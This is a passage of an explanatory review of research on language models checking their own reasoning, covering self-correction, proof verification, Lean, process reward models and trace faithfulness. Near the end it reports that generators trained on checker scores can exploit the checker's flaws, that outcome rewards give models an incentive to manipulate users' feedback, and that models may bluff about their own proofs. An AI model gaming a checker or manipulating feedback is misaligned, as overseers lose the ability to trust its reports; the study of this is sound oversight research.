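Claude recognised only a tenth of its errors but corrected almost three times as many. A model that solves the problem again can replace a wrong answer without noticing what was wrong with it. GPT-3.5's 82% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because Li asked for these judgements only on wrong solutions, and a model that calls every solution wrong would score 100%.

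Li concludes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, too few to establish that it is worse at correcting them than the other two models. It corrected five. The models also classified their own errors as calculation, logic or interpretation errors, and a model that misunderstands a problem may well misclassify its error too. Li also writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek corrected more errors with a hint (eight) than without one (five).

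Even if stronger models repair errors just as well, they have less to gain from trying. If a review corrects a share c of wrong answers and spoils a share b of right ones, accuracy changes by:

(1 − a) × c − a × b

GPT-3.5's corrections add about 9 percentage points to its accuracy, so the review improves accuracy overall as long as it makes fewer than 14% of right answers wrong. DeepSeek's corrections add only 1 point, a gain that would be canceled if the review made just over 1% of its right answers wrong.

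All three models are several generations old, but knowing that something is wrong is still the hard part with newer methods. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a model writes one complete thought at a time so that it can identify the faulty thought and resume from just before it. This gave an improvement of 15% to 31% when an outside source had established that the reasoning was wrong. Without that information, the method did at least as well as existing ones that rewrite the whole response.

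Telling a model where its error is may also help less than Tyen and colleagues' results suggest. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors. Pointing it to the most suspect words raised this to 19.9%. Those hints were approximate, but even an exact hint will not help much if the model lacks a necessary fact or a workable method.

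Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, had people read reasoning traces by Qwen3-8B. With ordinary prompts, the model explicitly acknowledged a possible error in 51% of its wrong traces, identified the flaw in 28% and improved its answer in 16%. A prompt that made it plan, monitor and evaluate its work raised the share of improved answers to 50%. The reported error rates imply about 12 corrections out of 24 errors with this prompt and 7 out of 43 with ordinary prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. However, the same prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, from 81% to 70% on school maths.

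### The same error in someone else's text

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it to its own text. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the false answer appears as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Other errors came from school maths solutions and from longer solutions that models had written. The measure is:

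blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text ÷ share corrected in the user's text)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' text and 28% of those in its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had a blind spot of 41%.

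Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after only 12% of the inserted errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached in thinking mode. So in most cases the model had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't start correcting it without the added word.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five common collections of training conversations, at least half of the examples contain none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two collections of traces from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 of them in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models have little or no blind spot. Subtracting a direction in the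 hidden states that reflects whose turn the text belongs to also led two small models to correct more of the errors in their own text. "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along that direction, so it probably works differently.

These results are encouraging for errors that someone else inserted, which the model might never have made itself. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have missed some of the rest because they lacked the knowledge, and others because they had it but still didn't use it. In either case, presenting the error as the user's did not make the check independent of the reasoning that had produced it.

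An overseer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they would have to add "Wait" after right answers too. Some of those right answers would then change, as Huang and colleagues found with longer requests for review. An experiment with only wrong answers can't measure this harm.

### Two wrong numbers that match

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced how a check can fail inside a model. They gave four models, with about 1.5 to 4 billion weights, simple word problems with worked solutions. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13, and therefore that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers changed the sum, the final answer or both, and had each model complete a sentence on whether the solution was valid.

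When the wrong number appeared in only one place, the four models judged 59% to 99% of cases correctly. They did much worse when the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the conclusion, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, fell to 12%.

The models mostly checked whether the sum matched the final answer, so they missed errors that made both numbers wrong in the same way. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that certain attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads, compare the digits of the two numbers. When they replaced the output of six such heads with the output from a problem containing only one wrong number, the models began to detect the matching errors.

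All the models could do the addition, and completed "5 + 8 =" correctly every time. But a probe could read the right sum from the hidden states only in the higher layers, after the comparison in the middle layers. To test whether this order was the problem, the researchers added the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the right sum was available, to layer 1. Detection of matching errors improved by around 81% (presumably percentage points), with little loss on problems with one wrong number.

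A model that reasons in writing can get around this obstacle by working out 5 + 8 again. Once it writes "13", the middle layers can compare 13 with 16 in the next pass, much as they could after the researchers' intervention. A model that sends its computation through some layers repeatedly, as *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra does, might be able to do the same without writing anything.

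Asking a model to check a sum works only if the model does the sum again. A model shown "5 + 8 = 16" may instead copy the number or repeat the argument that led to it. The finding therefore applies most directly to checks that require an immediate verdict, such as P(True), where the model must answer "yes" or "no" in a single pass. It is a weaker objection to checks with written reasoning, and weaker still if the checker solves the problem without seeing the first solution. The experiment covered only sums of two single-digit numbers, and large models may not check such sums in the same way.

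### Systems that check their own proofs

Research mathematics is a hard test of self-verification because there is often no answer key, and a correct conclusion is worth little without a valid argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when an ordinary model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

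They trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. A verifier can give the right score for an invented reason, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws it reported were real. Then they trained the model that writes the proofs to assess them as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its criticism

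The accuracy of the model's score for its own proof is 1 minus the distance from the verifier's score. A model with a fatally flawed proof earns nothing by calling it complete, and up to 0.24 by explaining the flaw. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the reward also encourages the model to fix the flaws it finds.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians confirmed these results. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

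As with agreement among samples, repeating a check helps only if the failures are independent. If each check independently has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, the chance that all 64 checks miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the flaw rests on a false theorem that the model always accepts, 64 checks are no more useful than one.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia also separates writing from checking. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier examines it and a reviser repairs it, until the verifier approves or the system gives up. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that when a model's final solution is separated from the long reasoning behind it, the model notices flaws it had missed. They suggest that training may encourage bluffing, or that the reasoning may mislead the model by making a wrong solution look more probable. The second explanation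 fits Fu and colleagues' finding that reasoning raises a model's confidence in wrong answers.

Aletheia often returns no answer, which is useful when experts have little time to check its work. Its error rate among the answers it does return depends heavily on the problems:

| Problems | Answers returned | Right among those graded |
|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-level proofs | 29 | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
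| FirstProof, version A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, version B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 |

FirstProof is a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of Aletheia, which used different base models, together solved six of the ten. But an overseer with only one version would have received one or two bad answers out of six. Experts recruited by Google graded the answers, and two of seven rejected an answer that the paper's table counts as right. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers gave no grades of their own in the first round and made the second a more formal benchmark.

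The Erdős problems come from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 answers that passed the verifier and that mathematicians could grade. The system used an older base model than in the other tests, but the difficulty of the problems matters too. When few attempts are correct, a verifier that rejects most wrong answers can still pass more wrong answers than correct ones. For example, if 70 of the 700 attempts were correct, the verifier would have passed 90% of the correct ones and only about 22% of the wrong ones. The researchers didn't grade the rejected answers, so the verifier's real rates are unknown.

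Another 50 answers correctly proved something other than what Erdős had meant. Often Aletheia had used the wrong one of two accepted meanings of a technical term, because nobody had told it which conventions the database uses. A verifier with the same misunderstanding would find no error in the proof. Only 13 of the 200 answers correctly answered the intended question.

### When the check lacks a fact

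One failure on FirstProof illustrates how missing knowledge can hide a faulty step. Version A's proof for problem 7 relied on a rule for multiplying Euler characteristics, numbers that summarise the shape of a space. The rule requires the space to be finite in a certain sense, and the proof didn't establish that. Aletheia's verifier accepted the proof. In a final review, Gemini marked it as fixable and revised it, but the experts still found a critical flaw.

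*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also found it difficult to refute this step precisely. Counterexamples are scarce on the web and absent from the model's stored knowledge. Without one, the model was likely to object to something harmless instead. The proof contains a process error, but a checker may lack the knowledge needed to see it.

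Tools reduced Aletheia's invented citations more than its calculation errors. Without web access, it most often erred by citing papers that don't exist, and less often by miscalculating. After it was trained to use search, it invented far fewer papers but began to misquote real ones. In one answer it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper that doesn't contain it. Letting it run Python code reduced calculation errors only slightly, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that it was already good at calculating. Search therefore reduces the crudest knowledge errors, but someone still has to check that the source supports the claim.

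### What a proof checker adds

A mathematician or a model can also write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every inference against fixed rules, so the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Lean rejects the proof if the model changes a sign without justification or uses a theorem without proving that its conditions hold.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Sign errors are easy to make and to overlook in a long argument, but a complete Lean proof of the same result could not have contained one. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers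 came with code that a computer can check. For the other 400 or so, readers depend on checks by people and models.

Three withdrawals in a day don't show how many errors remain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, objects that announced AI solutions are usually "a numerator without a denominator", because the failures go unreported. Here the number of attempts is roughly known, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems. But an overseer deciding whether to trust a manuscript needs to know what share of the released proofs are wrong.

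Lean can't determine whether a formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. In a discussion of the Erdős results on a forum for Lean users (Myers and Asher, 2026), Myers argued that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 valid ones, but would help less in deciding whether the valid ones had proved anything interesting. Aletheia solved one problem, Erdős-75, exactly as Erdős had published it, and experts then discovered that his wording was faulty. Lean also contains only a small part of the mathematical literature, which limits the theorems a model can use there.

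A formal proof can also be hard for people to learn from. An AI system called Aristotle wrote its solution to another Erdős problem in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a version for human readers that a mathematician wrote with substantial help from ChatGPT and checked by hand. The Lean proof is good reason to trust the result, but the readable version could still contain translation errors.

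### How much a passed self-check is worth

A self-check is better evidence against slips than against false beliefs, meaning wrong facts or rules that the model uses both when it answers and when it checks. Suppose that out of 100 answers 75 are right, 15 contain a slip and 10 rest on a false belief. The model's check rejects 90% of the slips, 10% of the right answers and none of the false beliefs. A second check works in the same way. The expected numbers of answers are:

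| | Right | Slips | False beliefs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 75 | 15 | 10 | 75% |
| Passed one self-check | 67.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 85% |
| Passed two self-checks | 60.75 | 0.15 | 10 | 86% |

The first check helps, but the second achieves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones the model can't detect. If the false beliefs are all wrong facts, a perfect lookup after the first check would correct them and raise the share of right answers to 98%. Passing a self-check makes a slip much less likely, so any remaining error is more likely to be factual, and the overseer should choose the next remedy accordingly.

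When a model reasons from a faulty rule, the overseer needs a check that doesn't use that rule, such as a calculator, Lean, a person or a separately trained checker. A different language model may also help, but two models can lack the same knowledge, as GPT-5.4's difficulty with Aletheia's proof illustrates.

The overseer can also make self-checks more independent with little effort. It can have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first solution, then compare the two. It can also present the solution in a new conversation as someone else's work, without the reasoning that led to it. To measure how much such a check adds, the overseer should test it on the model's own past errors and a sample of its right answers, because testing it on errors inserted by someone else makes it look far better than it is.

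## Training checkers to judge each step

Developers can also train a second model to check the first one's reasoning. Under outcome supervision, the checker learns only from whether final answers are right. Under process supervision, it learns from a label on each step of the reasoning and is called a process reward model.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using the GSM8K school maths problems. One of their examples shows that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, but then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and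 answered 12. Because the answer is right, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the false step.

### From traces to a trained checker

Uesato and colleagues chose problems on which their model's most common answer was wrong, because its solutions to these would contain many mistakes, and sampled three solutions to each. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

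The checker is itself a language model. It reads the problem and the steps so far, and gives a probability r that they are all correct. Training adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty for each step:

penalty = −[y × ln r + (1 − y) × ln(1 − r)]

Here y is 1 if the step is labeled correct and 0 if it is labeled incorrect. For a step labeled correct, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An outcome reward model can use the same formula, but y then depends only on the final answer and is the same for every step of a solution.

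A developer can use the finished checker to choose among answers. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem, added up the scores of the solutions that shared a final answer, and took the answer with the highest total. They compared this with a simple majority vote, for a model that had learned from human-written solutions and for one that had learned only from its own solutions with right final answers (the STaR method):

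| Model learned from | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome checker | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome checker | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process checker | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from final answers alone produced almost as many correct answers, but far more of them came from flawed reasoning. The outcome checker was surprisingly good at reducing flawed steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in subjects where bad reasoning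 leads to the right answer more often than it does in school maths. The last column is also noisy. The process checker's figure is 0.5% if both annotators must see a mistake and 6.5% if one is enough.

The following year, Lightman and colleagues applied process supervision to the harder competition problems in MATH. Their annotators rated steps as good, neutral or bad, producing PRM800K, which has 800,000 step labels, about eighty times as many as the earlier study. The process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the problems, and in this study the process checker clearly beat the outcome checker. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that the two studies differ because GSM8K problems take fewer steps, so the final answer is better evidence of whether each step is correct.

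### Labels without annotators

Human labels are expensive, especially when annotators need to know advanced mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* replaces them with rollouts. A model continues the solution from each step eight times, and a program compares the eight final answers with the answer key. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, which estimates the continuation value. A hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

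When a 67-billion-weight DeepSeek model sampled 256 solutions to each MATH problem, choosing among them with the resulting checker gave 47.0% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for an outcome checker. The researchers also used the checker to train the model that writes the solutions, rewarding it after every step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward came only at the end.

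A rollout label measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is valid. A model that continues from "2 days in a day", with six times two already worked out, will nearly always reach the correct answer, 12, so the invalid step would still be labeled as good.

The hard label is especially lenient. If a step is invalid but each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from it, at least one of eight will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and the step will pass. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a step is valid but the model has only a 10% chance of finishing the problem from there, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step is wrongly labeled invalid. Requiring at least four successes would let the invalid step pass only 6% of the time, but it would almost always reject the valid one.

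Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried every threshold from one to seven successes. The most lenient threshold, one success, worked best, probably because the data contained many valid steps on problems the model seldom solved.

A third source of labels is a proof checker, which avoids both the cost of annotators and the confusion between validity and usefulness. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a checker that reads proofs in ordinary language. The trained checker can still make mistakes, since Lean supplies only its training labels.

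### Combining the scores

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine each one's step scores into a single score, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If a solution has twenty steps and each scores 0.98, the product is about 0.67 and the lowest score is 0.98. An overseer who checks everything below 0.9 would check this solution if the scores were multiplied, but accept it if the lowest were used.

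The right way to combine step scores depends on what a score means. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct, with no further assumption needed. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) combines its scores this way. If the error rate is also the same at every step, the position of the first mistake follows a geometric distribution. With a 2% error rate, a 100-step solution has a 13% chance of containing no mistakes.

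If each score is instead the probability that a step is correct whatever happened before, the product is right only when errors are independent. The minimum is right when errors coincide as much as possible, so that whenever any step is wrong, the lowest-scoring step is wrong too. This could happen if one misreading of the question spoils everything. At the other extreme, errors might never occur together, and then their probabilities add up:

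1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.60

If a checker scores each of a solution's twenty steps at 0.98, the chance that the whole solution is sound could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution gives the most optimistic estimate.

The rules can also choose different solutions. A five-step solution with four steps scoring 0.98 and one scoring 0.80 has a product of 0.74, so multiplying ranks it above the twenty-step solution, whose product is 0.67. Taking the minimum ranks the twenty-step solution higher, 0.98 to 0.80. The scores also depend on how finely a program divides the trace. Merging the twenty steps into ten pairs, each scoring 0.96, leaves the product unchanged but lowers the minimum.

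Neither the product nor the minimum suits a checker trained on rollouts, because each of its scores already estimates the chance that the rest of the solution will go well. If a solution's scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the last score is 1.0, but the product is only 0.50 because it counts the same early uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for checkers trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from humans or a judging model. But using only the last score largely turns the checker back into an outcome reward model.

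### Finding the first wrong step

A checker's ability to choose good answers is weak evidence that it understands the steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this understanding more directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The problems range from school maths (GSM8K) through MATH to two sets of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At least three experts examined each solution, and the researchers kept it only if three agreed on where the first mistake was, or that there was none. They discarded about 30% for lack of agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

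The annotations show how often a right answer hides a mistake:

| Problems | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

These models are old and mostly small, so the percentages don't carry over to current ones. The trend is still a problem for rollout labels, which use right answers as evidence of right steps and so become less reliable as the problems get harder.

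A checker has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones:

F1 = 2 × (flawed accuracy × sound accuracy) ÷ (flawed accuracy + sound accuracy)

A checker that approves everything has 100% accuracy on sound solutions and 0% on flawed ones, so its F1 is 0.

Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare three sources of labels, training a seven-billion-weight checker on each. They also had each checker choose the best of eight solutions on seven sets of problems:

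| Labels from | Training solutions | Accuracy, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A judging model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three checkers rank in the opposite order when they choose answers instead of finding errors. Human labels produced the best error finder from the least data, but also the worst chooser of answers, though the gaps in choosing answers are small and a majority vote did better than all three (66.2%). One reason is that a good error finder gives low scores to right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and a test that counts only final answers penalises it for this. Developers who tune their checkers on that test reward them for ignoring the reasoning. Four of the published checkers that the researchers examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains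 the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which rollouts and a judging model gave the same location for the error. On the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and flawed steps, the checker trained on these labels found the mistake 56% of the time, compared with 28% for a checker trained on human labels and 1% for one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels. Later work also finds that direct evidence about steps is hard to replace. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 score on ProcessBench.

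A larger version of the filtered checker, with 72 billion weights, had an F1 of 78.3. It would be a real help in screening correct answers on Omni-MATH, about 48% of which have sound reasoning. The checker passes 79% of the sound solutions, wrongly flags the rest, and finds the mistake in 64.5% of the flawed ones. At least two-thirds of the answers it passes are therefore sound.

### Hard proofs

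ProcessBench scores turned out to be a poor guide to harder material. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems have no short answer to check. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and marked a step wrong if it used a result without enough justification or depended on an earlier mistake. The F1 for finding the first error fell sharply:

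| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The first two are the trained checkers from Zhang and colleagues, and the others are general models told to look for errors. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways a checker can fail: passing a flawed solution, rejecting a sound one, and noticing an error but blaming the wrong step. On these proofs, the weaker checkers mostly passed flawed solutions. Llama's scores imply that it found the first error in only about 1% of flawed solutions, because it approved nearly everything. In one case, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a fairly strong open checker accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

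GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when it had to mark every step and the researchers took the first step it marked wrong as its answer. Some weaker models got worse with that procedure, so a developer would have to test the procedure on each checker.

GPT-5 reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, whereas most of the trained checkers give a score immediately. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its F1 for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. More reasoning also improved the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 of its quick checks hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues think a checker needs to spend time on each step in turn.

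*StepWiser* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason about each step, using labels derived from checked final answers. The judge can therefore explain its verdict, but the labels still favor steps that help reach a correct answer.

All of these checkers are more than a year old, and current frontier models would probably do better. But the generators have improved too, and *Hard2Verify* found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. An overseer should therefore test a checker on errors from the model it will check.

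### False premises and bad inferences

A checker can miss a false fact for the same reason the generator wrote it. Suppose a trace begins "gold is element 78", multiplies 47 by 78 correctly and answers 3,666. If the checker has also stored 78 for gold, it may score every step close to 1, because the first line matches what it stored and every inference is valid.

Standard tests reveal little about this because they don't separate the two kinds of mistake. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, but they considered labelling the types intractable and didn't ask their annotators to do it. Rules for labelling training data often mix the types too. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond maths, a good step must be factually accurate, follow logically from the steps before it, and be easy to verify. A step that requires obscure references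 to verify counts as "bad". A low score can therefore mean that the fact is false, the inference is faulty, or the fact is true but little known.

One recent benchmark does report results by type. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, took 130 long traces without known errors and had GPT-5.4 insert mistakes. Knowledge errors are false or misused facts, logical errors are bad inferences or contradictions, and formal errors break strict rules such as those of arithmetic or programming syntax. A system with a memory for long traces and access to outside tools then looked for them, using one of five models. It found these shares of each type:

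| Model | Knowledge errors | Logical errors | Formal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 48% | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48% | 32% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 33% | 44% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 26% | 42% |

Formal errors were the easiest to find, as expected, since a program can often check for them. Four of the five models found a larger share of the knowledge errors than of the logical ones, which seems to contradict the worry about shared gaps. But the percentages imply that the benchmark has only about 21 knowledge errors, so one more detection changes a figure by almost five points. GPT-5.4 also inserted these errors, so it had to know that the facts were false, and other strong models will often know this too. The knowledge errors that matter most to an overseer are those that the generator makes by itself and the checker shares. Even the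 best model was wrong in more than a third of the cases it reported as knowledge errors.

A more reliable approach is to send facts and inferences to different checkers. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *When the Chain Breaks*. It splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then searches the web for evidence about the facts. For the inferences, a language model translates the sentences into logical formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the conclusion follows.

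Their example asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch date as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The web search should show that the date is wrong, since the launch was in 1990, while the logic program should confirm that the subtraction is valid. The overseer then knows to correct the date and keep the method. If the search finds no evidence, or sources that conflict, the system flags the claim and leaves the decision to the user. A flag warns of missing evidence, and the claim may well be true. As with Lean, the formulas may not match the meaning of the original sentences.

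Other researchers combine the two checks in one model. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a checker for systems that look up documents while they reason. The checker judges whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) covers biology laboratory protocols and predicts an error type along with a verdict on each step. Separate outputs like these would be more useful to an overseer than a single score, provided researchers test whether the predicted error type leads to the right remedy.

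*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, whose strict method GPT-5.4 struggled with on Aletheia's proof, handles missing knowledge differently. It splits a proof into the smallest possible deductions and allows three verdicts on each. A step is verified only if every result it uses has an exact statement together with a proof or a precise source. It is flawed only if the checker can produce explicit evidence of a flaw. Otherwise it stays open. The instructions forbid the checker from rescuing a step with a different argument or a loosely related paper. An open verdict means the checker couldn't settle the step. An overseer couldn't infer that from a score of 0.5, which could equally come from weak evidence of a mistake.

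### Acting on the scores

Step scores help an overseer mainly by showing where to look. A person reading a forty-step trace can start at the first low score and apply the intervention tests there by supplying a fact or a calculator. Probes on hidden states have so far been little better at locating failures than a rule based on length. An overseer can also use step scores to decide which answers to withhold. When Uesato and colleagues withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, the error rate among the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

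The scores measure the checker's judgement of a text, though, which may differ from the generator's own uncertainty. If the generator guesses that gold is element 79, a checker that has learned the number will score the line near 1. If the generator has learned an obscure fact that the checker hasn't, a correct line may get a low score. Li and Zhu's network reads the generator's hidden states, so it could in principle detect the guess. Comparing the generator's uncertainty with the step score might help an overseer, since high uncertainty and a high score would suggest a lucky guess or an error that both models share.

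The checker's scores become less reliable once a developer trains the generator on them. In one method, Uesato and colleagues had the model propose 96 versions of each step, then trained it to imitate the highest-scoring version. If each version has an independent 1% chance of being a flawed step that the checker scores above every sound one, the chance that at least one of the 96 is such a step is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%. A checker that is rarely wrong about a typical step can therefore be wrong about most of the selected ones, and the generator then learns to write more flawed steps like these.

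*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the checker without reasoning any better. Uesato and colleagues didn't see a dramatic case of this in their five rounds of training, but the training didn't reduce flawed reasoning. Of the right answers, 3.8% had a flawed step, compared with 3.5% when they used the process checker only to choose among solutions, a difference well within the noise.

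They also argue for process supervision in more capable systems. A model rewarded for outcomes has a reason to interfere with how people measure those outcomes, for instance by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people judge each action by itself, the model gets no reward for the action's later effects on their opinions, which removes one incentive to manipulate the feedback. The model still has an incentive to write steps that look good to the judge, and this incentive is stronger when the judge is a fixed model whose mistakes stay the same.

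*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation with a program instead of a learned judge, using rules derived from the kinds of input and output that the operation allows. A generator can't pass such a check through persuasive wording. But the method checks the form of a step better than its content. For example, a rule that requires a whole number will accept 78 as the atomic number of gold, although the correct number is 79.

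Where no program can do the checking, a developer can have people grade a sample of traces step by step and keep those grades out of the training. If the trained checker's scores keep rising while the human grades stay the same, the generator is learning to get higher scores from the checker without writing better steps. The graders would need sources as well as the traces, or they may accept the same false facts that the checker does.

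## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer

Process reward models and human graders score the text of a reasoning trace. They can catch a process error only if it appears in the trace, and correcting the error helps only if the answer depended on it. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

A faithful trace can still be wrong. If a model multiplies 47 by 79, drops a hundred in its written working and so answers 3,613, the trace is faithful, and an overseer can see from it where to intervene. If the model instead remembers 3,713 from its training text and writes out a correct multiplication anyway, the trace is correct but unfaithful, and checking it doesn't test how the model got the answer.

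### Four combinations

Call a trace sound if its facts are true and every step follows from what came before. There are then four cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | The reasoning justifies the answer, whether or not the model used it | The answer departs from the reasoning, for example because the model copied the result wrongly |
| Flawed trace | Two errors cancelled out, the model corrected the error without saying so, or it got the answer some other way | The flaw is the likely cause, so the intervention tests should start there |

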